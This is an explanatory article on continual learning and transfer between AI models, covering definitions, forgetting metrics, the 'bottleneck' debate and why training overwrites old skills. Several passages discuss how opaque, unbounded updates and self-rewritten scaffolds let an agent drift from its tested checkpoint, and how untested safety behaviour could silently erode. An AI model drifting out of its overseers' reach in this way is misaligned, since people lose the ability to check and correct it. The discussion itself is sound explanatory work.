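# Continual learning and transfer between AI models: the research, and what solving them would change for safety and oversight

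## How AI models learn, transfer and forget

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning from a stream of experience without losing what it learned before. People learn this way all their lives, but most AI models do not. Once a developer has trained, tested and released a model, the model itself stops changing, however many conversations it takes part in. Transfer between models is also limited, because what one model has learned does not normally reach another unless someone trains that one too. Both problems are old in machine learning, but they have become practical concerns now that companies give AI systems long jobs of the sort that people get better at with experience.

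### From training to release

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The network stores what it learns across a great many weights, and nobody writes it in as rules or entries.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains it further on narrower data, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earns reward, which may come from people's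 judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Safety training, meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, relies largely on these same methods, so its results are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

After release, a model takes in new information through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Learning from that text is called in-context learning. For example, a model shown three invoices with the right budget codes may well code the fourth correctly. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model loses what it learned when the session ends.

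Developers freeze a model's weights partly because updating them is expensive. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, argues that the expense and technical difficulty of updating weights often, or differently for each user, hold back combined learning systems more than any inadequacy in the methods. New training can also damage old abilities, and ordinary use rarely provides clear feedback. A user who abandons a conversation may have received a bad answer, or one so good that they had nothing left to ask. Freezing the weights also means that the public gets the same ones the testers examined.

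Developers do bring out revised versions, so "frozen" describes a model between releases.

### What counts as continual learning

In the classical research setting, data arrive as a sequence of tasks, and the learner has little or no access to the old data when a new task comes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, describe the goal as a model that learns the tasks one at a time yet behaves as if it had seen them all together. They accept that retraining on all the old and new data achieves this, but object to the computing and storage it needs and to the privacy problems of keeping old data. Continual learning therefore has to use less computing and storage than periodic retraining, but only has to match its quality.

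Retraining a model on all its past data is sometimes impractical. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that forecast maintenance needs at the engineering company Bosch, where 25 product configurations appeared over five years and the machines produced too much sensor data to store and reuse in full. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This figure is best read as a saving over other practical methods, not over full retraining. It also comes from models of industrial sensor data, which are very different from chatbots.

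The classical setting takes a good deal for granted. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, identify three assumptions in it: that learning happens in a dedicated stage before release, that the weights hold the results, and that the updates come from gradient-based training (small steps in whichever direction reduces error) on data that someone supplies. Systems built on language models now break all three. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, give a definition loose enough to cover them:

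(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for anything the system retains outside the weights, and e for the new experience. U is the update rule, which turns the old weights and state into new ones. In a frozen model, θ stays fixed and only s changes.

For safety, much depends on when the updating happens. A 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, to which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* belongs, makes this the test: an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, that is, while it is in use. It is an effective one to the extent that it

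1. constantly undergoes such updates,
2. learns useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from them, and
3. does not catastrophically forget what it could do before.

"Persistent" and "forget" refer to different failures. A chatbot that starts each session afresh isn't persistent, because it reverts to its earlier state. Forgetting happens when new training overwrites an old skill. The last condition rules out sharp losses of existing ability, but it can't require perfect retention, since people's skills fade too.

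By this definition, a company that retrains its model once a year does not have a continual learner, but a frozen chatbot that saves notes is already a weak one. How well such a chatbot learns is hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and surrounding software on 120 professional tasks, each a series of five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. The weights stayed frozen, but saved notes and skills carried over. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in its Claude Code software, completed 47.7% of the assignments. It completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. Low scores can reflect hard assignments as much as poor learning, so these figures don't measure learning alone.

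### The five parts of an agent that can change

An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it plan, use tools and act. Five parts of it can receive lasting updates.

- The weights. Training can change all of them, or only an adapter, a small set of added weights that learns while the main model stays fixed.
- The context window, if the agent carries a record of its earlier work, or a summary of it, from one task into the next.
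- External memory: notes or files that the system saves and reads back in later sessions. Coding agents already keep instruction files of this kind.
- The scaffold, which is the program around the model. It decides when to call the model and what text to put in front of it. An update might add a step that checks the total before an invoice goes out.
- The tools, such as a calendar, a search engine, or a script that the agent wrote last week and kept.

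*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, describes a trade-off in where a system stores what it learns. Context and memory keep information within a limited scope. Separate modules isolate what is new, but they take up storage and the system needs some way of choosing between them. Shared weights allow the most reuse but let new learning interfere with old.

### One correction, three assistants

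Suppose an office assistant files an invoice from a supplier, Hartley, under the general office budget. The manager then tells the assistant that Hartley's invoices belong to the building project.

If the assistant is a frozen model with no memory, it files Hartley's invoices correctly for the rest of the session, because the correction is still in its context window. When a new session opens on Tuesday, it puts them under the office budget again. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from context into weights, defines the context gap as performance with the information in context minus performance without it. If the assistant files 95% of Hartley's invoices correctly with the correction in context and 10% without it, the gap is 85 points and the problem is memory. If it scored 10% both ways, the problem would more likely be its ability to do the task at all.

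With a notes file, the same frozen model can write "Hartley: building project" on Monday and read the line back on Tuesday. The manager can open the file and correct or delete the line. The assistant may still write the note too broadly ("invoices go to the building project"), or the scaffold may fail to fetch it when it's needed.

An assistant that updates its weights does not need a note. Overnight, a training run adjusts the weights using Monday's correction, and on Tuesday the assistant files Hartley correctly. It may also do better with a second building supplier that nobody mentioned, or it may start charging the stationery to the building project. The manager cannot look up which of these has happened and has to test for it. Restoring Monday's checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights from before the change, would undo the mistake along with everything else the assistant had learned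 since. If a thousand offices share the model, either they all receive the correction about Hartley or the developer must maintain separate weights for each, and that expense is why most models are kept frozen.

### Legible or opaque, bounded or unbounded

The notes file is a legible update, meaning that people can read and check it, while the overnight change to the weights is opaque. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates, which keep the agent close to the checkpoint that its developer tested before release, from unbounded ones, which can let it drift arbitrarily far from that checkpoint. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

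A change to an AI system can be readable without being bounded. An agent that freely rewrites its own scaffold and tools makes changes in readable code, yet after six months it may have little in common with the system that the testers saw. An adapter that a developer limits tightly and can remove at will is closer to bounded, though nobody can read it. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, because a small change to the weights or a single sentence in a notes file can alter behaviour a great deal. A developer would need to bound the change in behaviour, which is much harder to measure than the size of an adapter or the length of a file.

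Learning that is both opaque and unbounded is the most worrying combination, because nobody can read what the agent has learned or easily remove it when the agent misbehaves. In the scheme of *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), external stores suit records that must last and be auditable, while weight updates suit stable skills that an agent uses constantly. A developer who keeps everything in text for the sake of oversight may therefore end up with a less capable agent.

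### Two meanings of transfer

Within one model, transfer is the effect that learning one task has on another. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts. The mathematician learns the next one faster, which is forward transfer, and learning it may also deepen their grasp of earlier ones, which is backward transfer. Both kinds of transfer can also be harmful, and catastrophic forgetting is severely harmful backward transfer.

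Transfer between models means getting what one model has learned into another. Copying a model's weights is useful, but it only produces a second copy of that model and doesn't change a different one. A weight has meaning only in combination with the others around it, so nobody can move a skill directly from one network into a network of another design. The usual method is distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher. It can require little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Plain-text notes can transfer some knowledge without training because a different model can read them, though how well it uses them depends on its own abilities.

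Both meanings apply when a model acts as its own teacher. A developer can collect the answers the office assistant gives with Monday's correction in its context, then train the same model to give those answers without the correction.

### How researchers measure it

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) set out a simple scheme that researchers still use. They train a model on one task after another and, after each one, test it on all of them. The made-up results below show the percentage correct for an assistant that learns three office tasks in order.

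| Tested | Invoices | Letters | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After learning invoices | 80 | 30 | 25 |
| After learning letters | 84 | 90 | 36 |
| After learning scheduling | 70 | 84 | 86 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row: (70 + 84 + 86) / 3 = 80.

Backward transfer is the average change in the scores on earlier tasks, from just after the model learned each task to the end of training. The score on invoices fell from 80 to 70 and the score on letters fell from 90 to 84, so backward transfer is (−10 − 6) / 2 = −8.

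Forgetting instead measures how far each task's final score falls below its best earlier score. The score on invoices peaked at 84, because learning letters had helped a little, and ended at 70, a drop of 14. Averaging that with the other task's drop of 6 gives (14 + 6) / 2 = 10.

Forward transfer is the model's score on each later task just before it trains on that task, minus the untrained model's score, averaged over those tasks. The model scored 30 on letters and 36 on scheduling just before training on each, and the untrained model scored 20 on both, so forward transfer is (10 + 16) / 2 = 13.

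Papers sometimes use the same name for different formulas. Wang and colleagues define forward transfer as the score after training on the task, minus the score of a fresh model trained on that task alone. If fresh models reached 86 on both letters and scheduling, the same assistant would get (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. This formula measures how much earlier training improves the final score, while the first formula measures the head start it gives. Signs also vary. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) uses "negative backward transfer", on which this assistant scores +8 and lower is better. Comparing figures across papers without checking the formulas can therefore mislead.

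Real results can be far worse than these. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave a small network 20 versions of a handwritten-digit recognition task, each with the digits rotated to a different angle. The network got 89% right when it trained on all the examples shuffled together, with five passes through the data. When it trained on the tasks in sequence, with five passes over each, it got 43% right and backward transfer was −40 points. With a single pass over each task, it got 53% right and backward transfer was −8 points, so in this case more practice on each new task meant more forgetting of the old ones.

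A good score on one measure can hide a bad one on another. On LIBERO, a benchmark for robot learning covered in *Physical AI*, plain fine-tuning on one task after another can beat methods designed for lifelong learning at forward transfer while retaining less. All of these measures also cover only what the table has a column for. If nobody keeps testing whether the office assistant still refuses to forge an invoice, it could stop refusing entirely and its average accuracy would still be 80.

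## Why continual learning and transfer are called bottlenecks

People who call continual learning a bottleneck think small repeated mistakes, such as an office assistant misfiling the same supplier's invoices every week, are together the main reason AI hasn't taken over more office jobs, and perhaps the main gap between AI and human intelligence. Others think notes, long context windows and regular new models will be enough. Both sides tend to confuse whether AI needs continual learning to replace a worker over months with whether it needs it to make great advances. The events of 2026 suggest that AI might need it for the first but not the second.

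### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) set out the best-known version of the argument in June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and his main complaint was that they never got better.

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
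2. A frozen model improves only within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's first few paragraphs of an essay, its later suggestions became good, but the next session started from nothing.
3. Longer instructions don't replace practice. Imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written advice to the next, who has never touched the instrument. No set of notes would be good enough.
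4. So a model can do many of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Playing the saxophone is a physical skill, whereas "Hartley's invoices go to the building project" can be written in one line, so that step depends on how much of an ordinary job is like playing the saxophone. Patel's second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, has a better example. A biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to solve it. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job involves a hundred such small judgements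 a day. It would never be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for each of them, and a human worker doesn't need one.

In the same essay, Patel notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. This argument is less convincing, because a company with products to sell this year has good reason to train in Excel skills now, even if it expects that training to be unnecessary in two years.

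Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion from a more general premise. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), they describe the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, and the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. More training before release can't solve this, because nobody knows in advance where the agent will end up. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet.

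Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, so they have a stake in the claim. The hypothesis is a good reason to want models to keep learning after release, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights, since a notes file can also adapt a model to a particular office.

### Whether notes can hold a new idea

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that notes have a deeper limit. In the discussion of a March 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines a developer training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks questions that go beyond what the books cover. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

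Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, processing the context for each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within one such pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. In a subject like linear algebra, the ideas build on each other, and nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. If the subject needs more steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't work through it in one pass. Byrnes thinks that writing notes along the way doesn't help, because the model reads them in the next pass with the same unchanged weights, like one more page of a textbook it can't follow. A student's notes help her because her brain has changed since she began the course. If she could send them back to herself before it started, she would still have weeks of study ahead.

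A commenter replied that written text carries results from the last layer back to the first. Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write a short explanation, and later passes can start from that instead of the raw textbook. Reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that work. The disagreement is over whether any text, however good, could convey a whole new field in a single pass, and as Byrnes says, nobody has run the experiment.

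The commenter also doubted that AI research needs learning this deep. Statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and models pick these up in training. If that is enough for AI research, frozen models could automate much of it and then help find a way for models to learn continually.

### The separate case for transfer

A model could remember everything it was taught and still be a poor worker if it could apply each lesson only to the case where it was learned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In robotics, for example, people need very little practice to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough, according to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Yet developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to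 pick up dishes. Andrew Lampinen, who wrote *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, considers this kind of transfer the weakest part of continual learning in current language models, which don't learn a new field as efficiently as their training on a vast number of tasks should allow.

Commentators name continual learning as a bottleneck far more often than transfer. Transfer is usually called generalisation or mentioned as one item in a list, as in the textbook chapter *AGI Systems*, which lists it with persistent memory and causal reasoning. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the better an assistant generalised from one correction about the supplier Hartley, the fewer corrections it would need about other suppliers.

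Transfer between models comes up in this debate mostly as a reason why solving continual learning would matter so much. People can't copy a skill directly into a colleague's head, but Patel points out that copies of an AI could combine what they learn, so that one system would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. Such a system might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms. Patel's December essay also reports a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could learn on the job and a central "hive mind" model could then learn from all of them by distillation. Sutton expects a simpler approach, in which developers copy an agent that has already learned a great deal and let the copy keep learning, instead of training a new one from the internet at huge expense.

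Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He guesses that the gains would follow a power law. Suppose, for illustration, that errors fall by a fifth each time the number of copies grows tenfold. A thousandfold increase, from a thousand copies to a million, would then leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 of the errors, or about half.

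Pooling is also in some tension with the rest of Patel's case. If the knowledge models lack is specific to one company, lessons from other companies won't supply much of it, and many businesses won't let a developer train on their internal data anyway. Javed makes a related complaint about the coding company Cursor, which updates models using batches of data from its many users. Javed says a user who wants to teach the model something specific doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Pooling would work best for skills that many workplaces share, including getting to know a new workplace quickly.

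### A score of zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most formal statement of the gap. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses a standard theory of human intelligence to divide these qualities into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

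Long-term memory storage was the only one of the ten on which both models scored zero. It covers linking pieces of information, such as a user and their preferences (4 points), remembering the gist of stories and events (3 points), and recalling things word for word (3 points). Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows a "capability contortion", a strength that developers use to compensate for a weakness. These windows are expensive and become impractical when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

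The zero partly reflects what the test counts. Sample questions include recalling a grocery list and summarising the ending of a draft novel from the day before, which a frozen chatbot with a good notes file could do. The test also measures memory more directly than learning. The blogger chrhenning points out in *Continual Learning* that a system can store and retrieve its experiences without getting better at anything. A model might therefore earn all ten points and still be unable to improve with practice, as a student does in Patel's saxophone example.

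Weighting the ten scores equally is another weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new can be called generally intelligent, however many points it gets for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say a model that scored 90% overall but zero for memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with averages that penalise low individual scores. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, but their geometric mean, which is based on their product, is only 1.9 (with a tiny number standing in for the zero). On a measure like that, a zero for memory would pull down the overall score.

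The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no later model. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The other nine abilities add up to 90%, so such a model would need more than half marks for memory. Khoja and Hiscott think that ordinary engineering can close every other gap but that memory needs a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. In a note added to the article later, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident of the forecast.

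### Why others expect workarounds to be enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", according to Khoja and Hiscott's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. In remarks the article quotes, he argued that models already learn within the context window, that developers could train them specifically to do this well, and that a model could even update its weights partway through a context. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That was optimistic, since Millidge still spoke of continual learning as unsolved when Patel (2026) interviewed him and others in September for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

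Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that anyone needs to solve continual learning directly. Lambert expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains how this might work. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context window permanently, and longer documentation that it can look up. Current systems don't do this very well, because writing good notes requires a model to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. The post argues that developers can train this ability like any other.

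It also estimates how long the notes would fit in the context window. If the window holds a million tokens and half is kept free for the current task, ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes, compress them and continue from there.

Commenters objected that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't become a champion that way, because much of a champion's skill can't be put into words. The post's author replied that a model could write down its mistakes and improve from game to game. Those notes would help, but nobody in the exchange showed that they would make the model anywhere near as good as training does.

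In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether weak on-the-job learning is what holds models back. In mid-2025, AI agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, and three hours is too short for such learning to explain the difference. Greenblatt also thought that people learn at work by something much like reinforcement learning: they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. On that view, AI differs from people only in degree, in that it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example.

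Large numbers of copies might make up for slow learning. A commenter on the December essay imagined an AI company's agents as a single collective that notices a missing skill, builds the practice environments and trains the next model. Even if the collective needed a thousand times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could gather it quickly. The commenter also recognised that the collective couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Many jobs also involve important events that are too rare to learn from in this way.

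Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a different reply, accepting that AI needs a new approach but denying that this means a long wait. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years has a t / (t + s) chance of lasting another s years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so the chance of going another three years without an equally important advance is 9 / (9 + 3) = 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of one within three years. The estimate is very rough because it rests on the length of one gap, but it does show that even if AI needs a breakthrough, it isn't necessarily decades away.

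### What frozen models did in 2026

Frozen models have now done things that many people thought would need a more human kind of learner. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Such results make it very hard to argue that AI can't make great advances without learning after release. Lampinen had already written that continual learning is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal, because a model can reach new results in a field even if a mathematician would learn it more efficiently.

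The results also weaken one of Patel's arguments. In December 2025 he found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve continual learning, which people had failed to solve for most of a century. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for longer. But mathematics suits frozen models unusually well, because the background knowledge is in the training data and a computer can often check the answer, whereas testing a new learning algorithm takes long, expensive experiments. Byrnes's claim is harder to test against these results, because Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, and building one doesn't necessarily require a new set of concepts.

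Results on transfer also changed quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two leading models scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup.

AI also writes most of the code at leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, told Patel in September that a model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make that person 100 times more productive. Work gets held up wherever the model has worse judgement than a person or can't check its own work well enough. These limits are closer to Greenblatt's explanation than to Patel's. But Schulman also described a pattern in which people are amazed by a new model, then find that it feels dumb after a month or so. This could be because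 users keep learning and the model doesn't, but they could equally be discovering its faults.

Whether a model can replace a worker over months remains a much more open question. Baseten (2026), a company that trains and runs models for businesses, considers continual learning "essentially solved" for narrow tasks such as extracting data from documents, where a firm can retrain the model whenever its data change. This periodic retraining works because the task stays the same and examples are plentiful, and neither is true of an employee's work.

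Patel's test is whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and audience as deeply as a human editor does. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would manage this for any white-collar job by 2032. By September 2026 his team was using an AI agent, working from a file of notes on his preferences, to suggest edits and propose clips. Proposing clips was one of the tasks on which AI had disappointed him the year before. This account comes from a sponsor's advertisement on his podcast, so it is weak evidence of the agent's quality. Patel still employs his human editors.

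## Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A model can keep learning after deployment if its training continues, but this can weaken its earlier skills. A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, and ordinary training changes those weights to reduce error on the current data. If the old data are missing, training includes no measure of whether old skills are getting worse.

### An example with two weights

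Consider a tiny model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and task B requires 0 for the input (1, 1). If the model has learned A with the weights (1, 0), it outputs 1 for both inputs, which is right for A but wrong for B.

Training then continues on B alone. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. Both of B's inputs are 1, so the two weights fall by equal amounts until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets B right, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

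The weights (1, −1) solve both A and B, so the model had enough capacity for both tasks. But any two weights that sum to zero solve B, and gradient descent moved to the nearest such pair. Hou and colleagues describe the ideal goal of continual learning as a low total loss over every task so far, but training on B alone reduces only the loss on B.

A single training step on B has this effect on A:

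change in A's output = −(step size) × (error on B) × (A's input · B's input)

The last term is the dot product of the two inputs, (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1) and A's output falls by 0.1. If B's input had been (0, 1), the dot product would have been zero and training on B would not have changed A's output. In a deep network, the dot product of the two gradients replaces that of the inputs, and researchers call the harmful case gradient interference. Overlap can also help. If A's output had been too high, the same step would have improved it, and backward transfer would have been positive.

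Each further step on B does more damage to A. This fits Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's result on rotated digits, where the network forgot far more after five passes over each new task than after one.

If training now returns to A, only w₁ moves, and the weights become (1, −0.5). Another round on B takes them to (0.75, −0.75), where A's error is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Each further pair of rounds halves the error again, and the weights approach (1, −1). Real networks can behave similarly. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained a network in ten episodes, each introducing a new task and retraining the network on the old ones. The network needed the retraining every time, but apart from the first two tasks, the later a task was introduced, the more slowly the network forgot it.

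### A problem from the study of memory

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic interference in 1989, in the small networks of the time. It mattered to psychology as much as to engineering, because researchers wanted to use neural networks as models of the mind, and people learn most things in sequence without forgetting what they already knew. In a 1999 review, Robert French argued that the shared weights that cause networks to forget also let them generalise.

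In one theory, the brain avoids the problem by using two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, and the cortex then learns from it slowly, mixed in with other experiences. This mixing has the same effect as alternating between A and B. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the idea strongly influenced machine learning, where training on stored past examples alongside new ones is called replay. Storing every example looked impractical as the number of tasks grew, so researchers tried many other remedies.

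### Where a language model forgets

Language models have a form of interference that the two-weight example doesn't capture. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained several models on new text, mostly Korean, and froze one group of weights at a time to see which caused the forgetting. Much of it came from the output embeddings, the weights that set how likely the model is to choose each token. Freezing the output embeddings with the weakest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six set-ups, with no loss of new learning. In the sixth, the smallest model collapsed at its usual learning rate.

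At each step, training raises the score of the token that came next and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. Many English words never come next in Korean text, so training on it only lowers their scores. The gradients that lower them are tiny, but Adam, a widely used method for turning gradients into weight changes, divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Tiny gradients that always point the same way therefore produce full-sized steps.

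The amount of forgetting depends heavily on the new data. In a model with 410 million weights, prediction error on the old text rose by 0.04 nats after training on mathematics, 0.08 after computer code and 0.66 after Korean. Forgetting increased with the share of the old text made up of tokens that were rare in the new data, which was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. When the new data were English instructions, with few unfamiliar tokens, most of the forgetting moved to the model's inner layers. Freezing those layers to protect old skills often reduced new learning, which also happens there.

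### Lost or hard to reach

A model that fails an old task may still contain the information it needs to do that task. Psychologists have long distinguished stored memories from accessible ones, and a similar distinction applies to networks. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) explains that the remaining information may be out of line with the layer that reads it, less active, or harder to decode.

A standard test of whether a network retains information about a forgotten task is to train a simple linear classifier on its internal activity. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), the classifier was only about a percent less accurate than the original model for two common types of image network. The layers nearest the output had changed the most. When the network was retrained on the old task, it quickly recovered its performance and then surpassed a model trained only on that task. Because the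 classifier needs labelled examples of the old task, the test shows that the information is still there, but it doesn't show that the model can use it unaided.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that language models can also recover lost abilities after a few old examples, or even a differently worded prompt. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises one explanation, which is that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task it is meant to do. An AI office assistant fine-tuned on invoices might answer a request for a letter with a budget code, although it can still write letters.

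Some knowledge does seem to disappear. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) argues that the usual comparison ignores how little the network gained from each task. Suppose a classifier reading the network's internal activity scores 70% on a task before the network trains on it, 75% afterwards and 70.5% once the network has moved on. The network has lost 4.5 of the 5 points it gained, or 90%. On this relative measure, the networks lost almost everything they had gained from each task except the first few, in their internal activity as well as their answers.

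The two findings are compatible if forgetting has a fast part and a slow part, as the experiments in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggest. All the old facts quickly become harder to retrieve, by an amount that depends on what the new data have in common, while each fact also weakens separately and more slowly. Brief training would then mostly make old knowledge harder to retrieve, but continued training would gradually erase it.

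Even hidden knowledge can be hard to restore without retraining. When Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift in the output embeddings after training, they recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten, because other changes in the same weights had compensated for it. Quick relearning helps only if somebody notices the loss and still has suitable examples, and neither may be true for an assistant that updates itself every night.

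### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. The best-known evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers divided ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained a network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new images of the same two kinds. They never tested it on old tasks, and the tasks didn't get harder on average, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it was at best slightly better than a simple linear model, and with some settings it was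 worse.

In another experiment, the network began with five classes of image and received five more at a time, up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, as you'd expect from positive transfer. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting couldn't explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old classes.

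Dohare and colleagues found several changes inside networks that had lost plasticity. In a test with scrambled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. A dead unit outputs zero for every input, so its gradient is also zero and training can't change the weights that feed it. The network's weights had also grown, and its units had become more redundant. These changes are only part of the explanation, because dropout, a common training technique, increased the loss of plasticity without making any of them noticeably worse.

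In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) reply that these tests switch tasks abruptly, whereas most real change is gradual. The word "sick", for example, gradually came to mean "cool" while keeping its old meaning. They used a standard test in which a network memorises random labels for images of digits, and the labels change with every task. With abrupt changes, the network's accuracy on its training data fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect, but steps of 50% helped much less.

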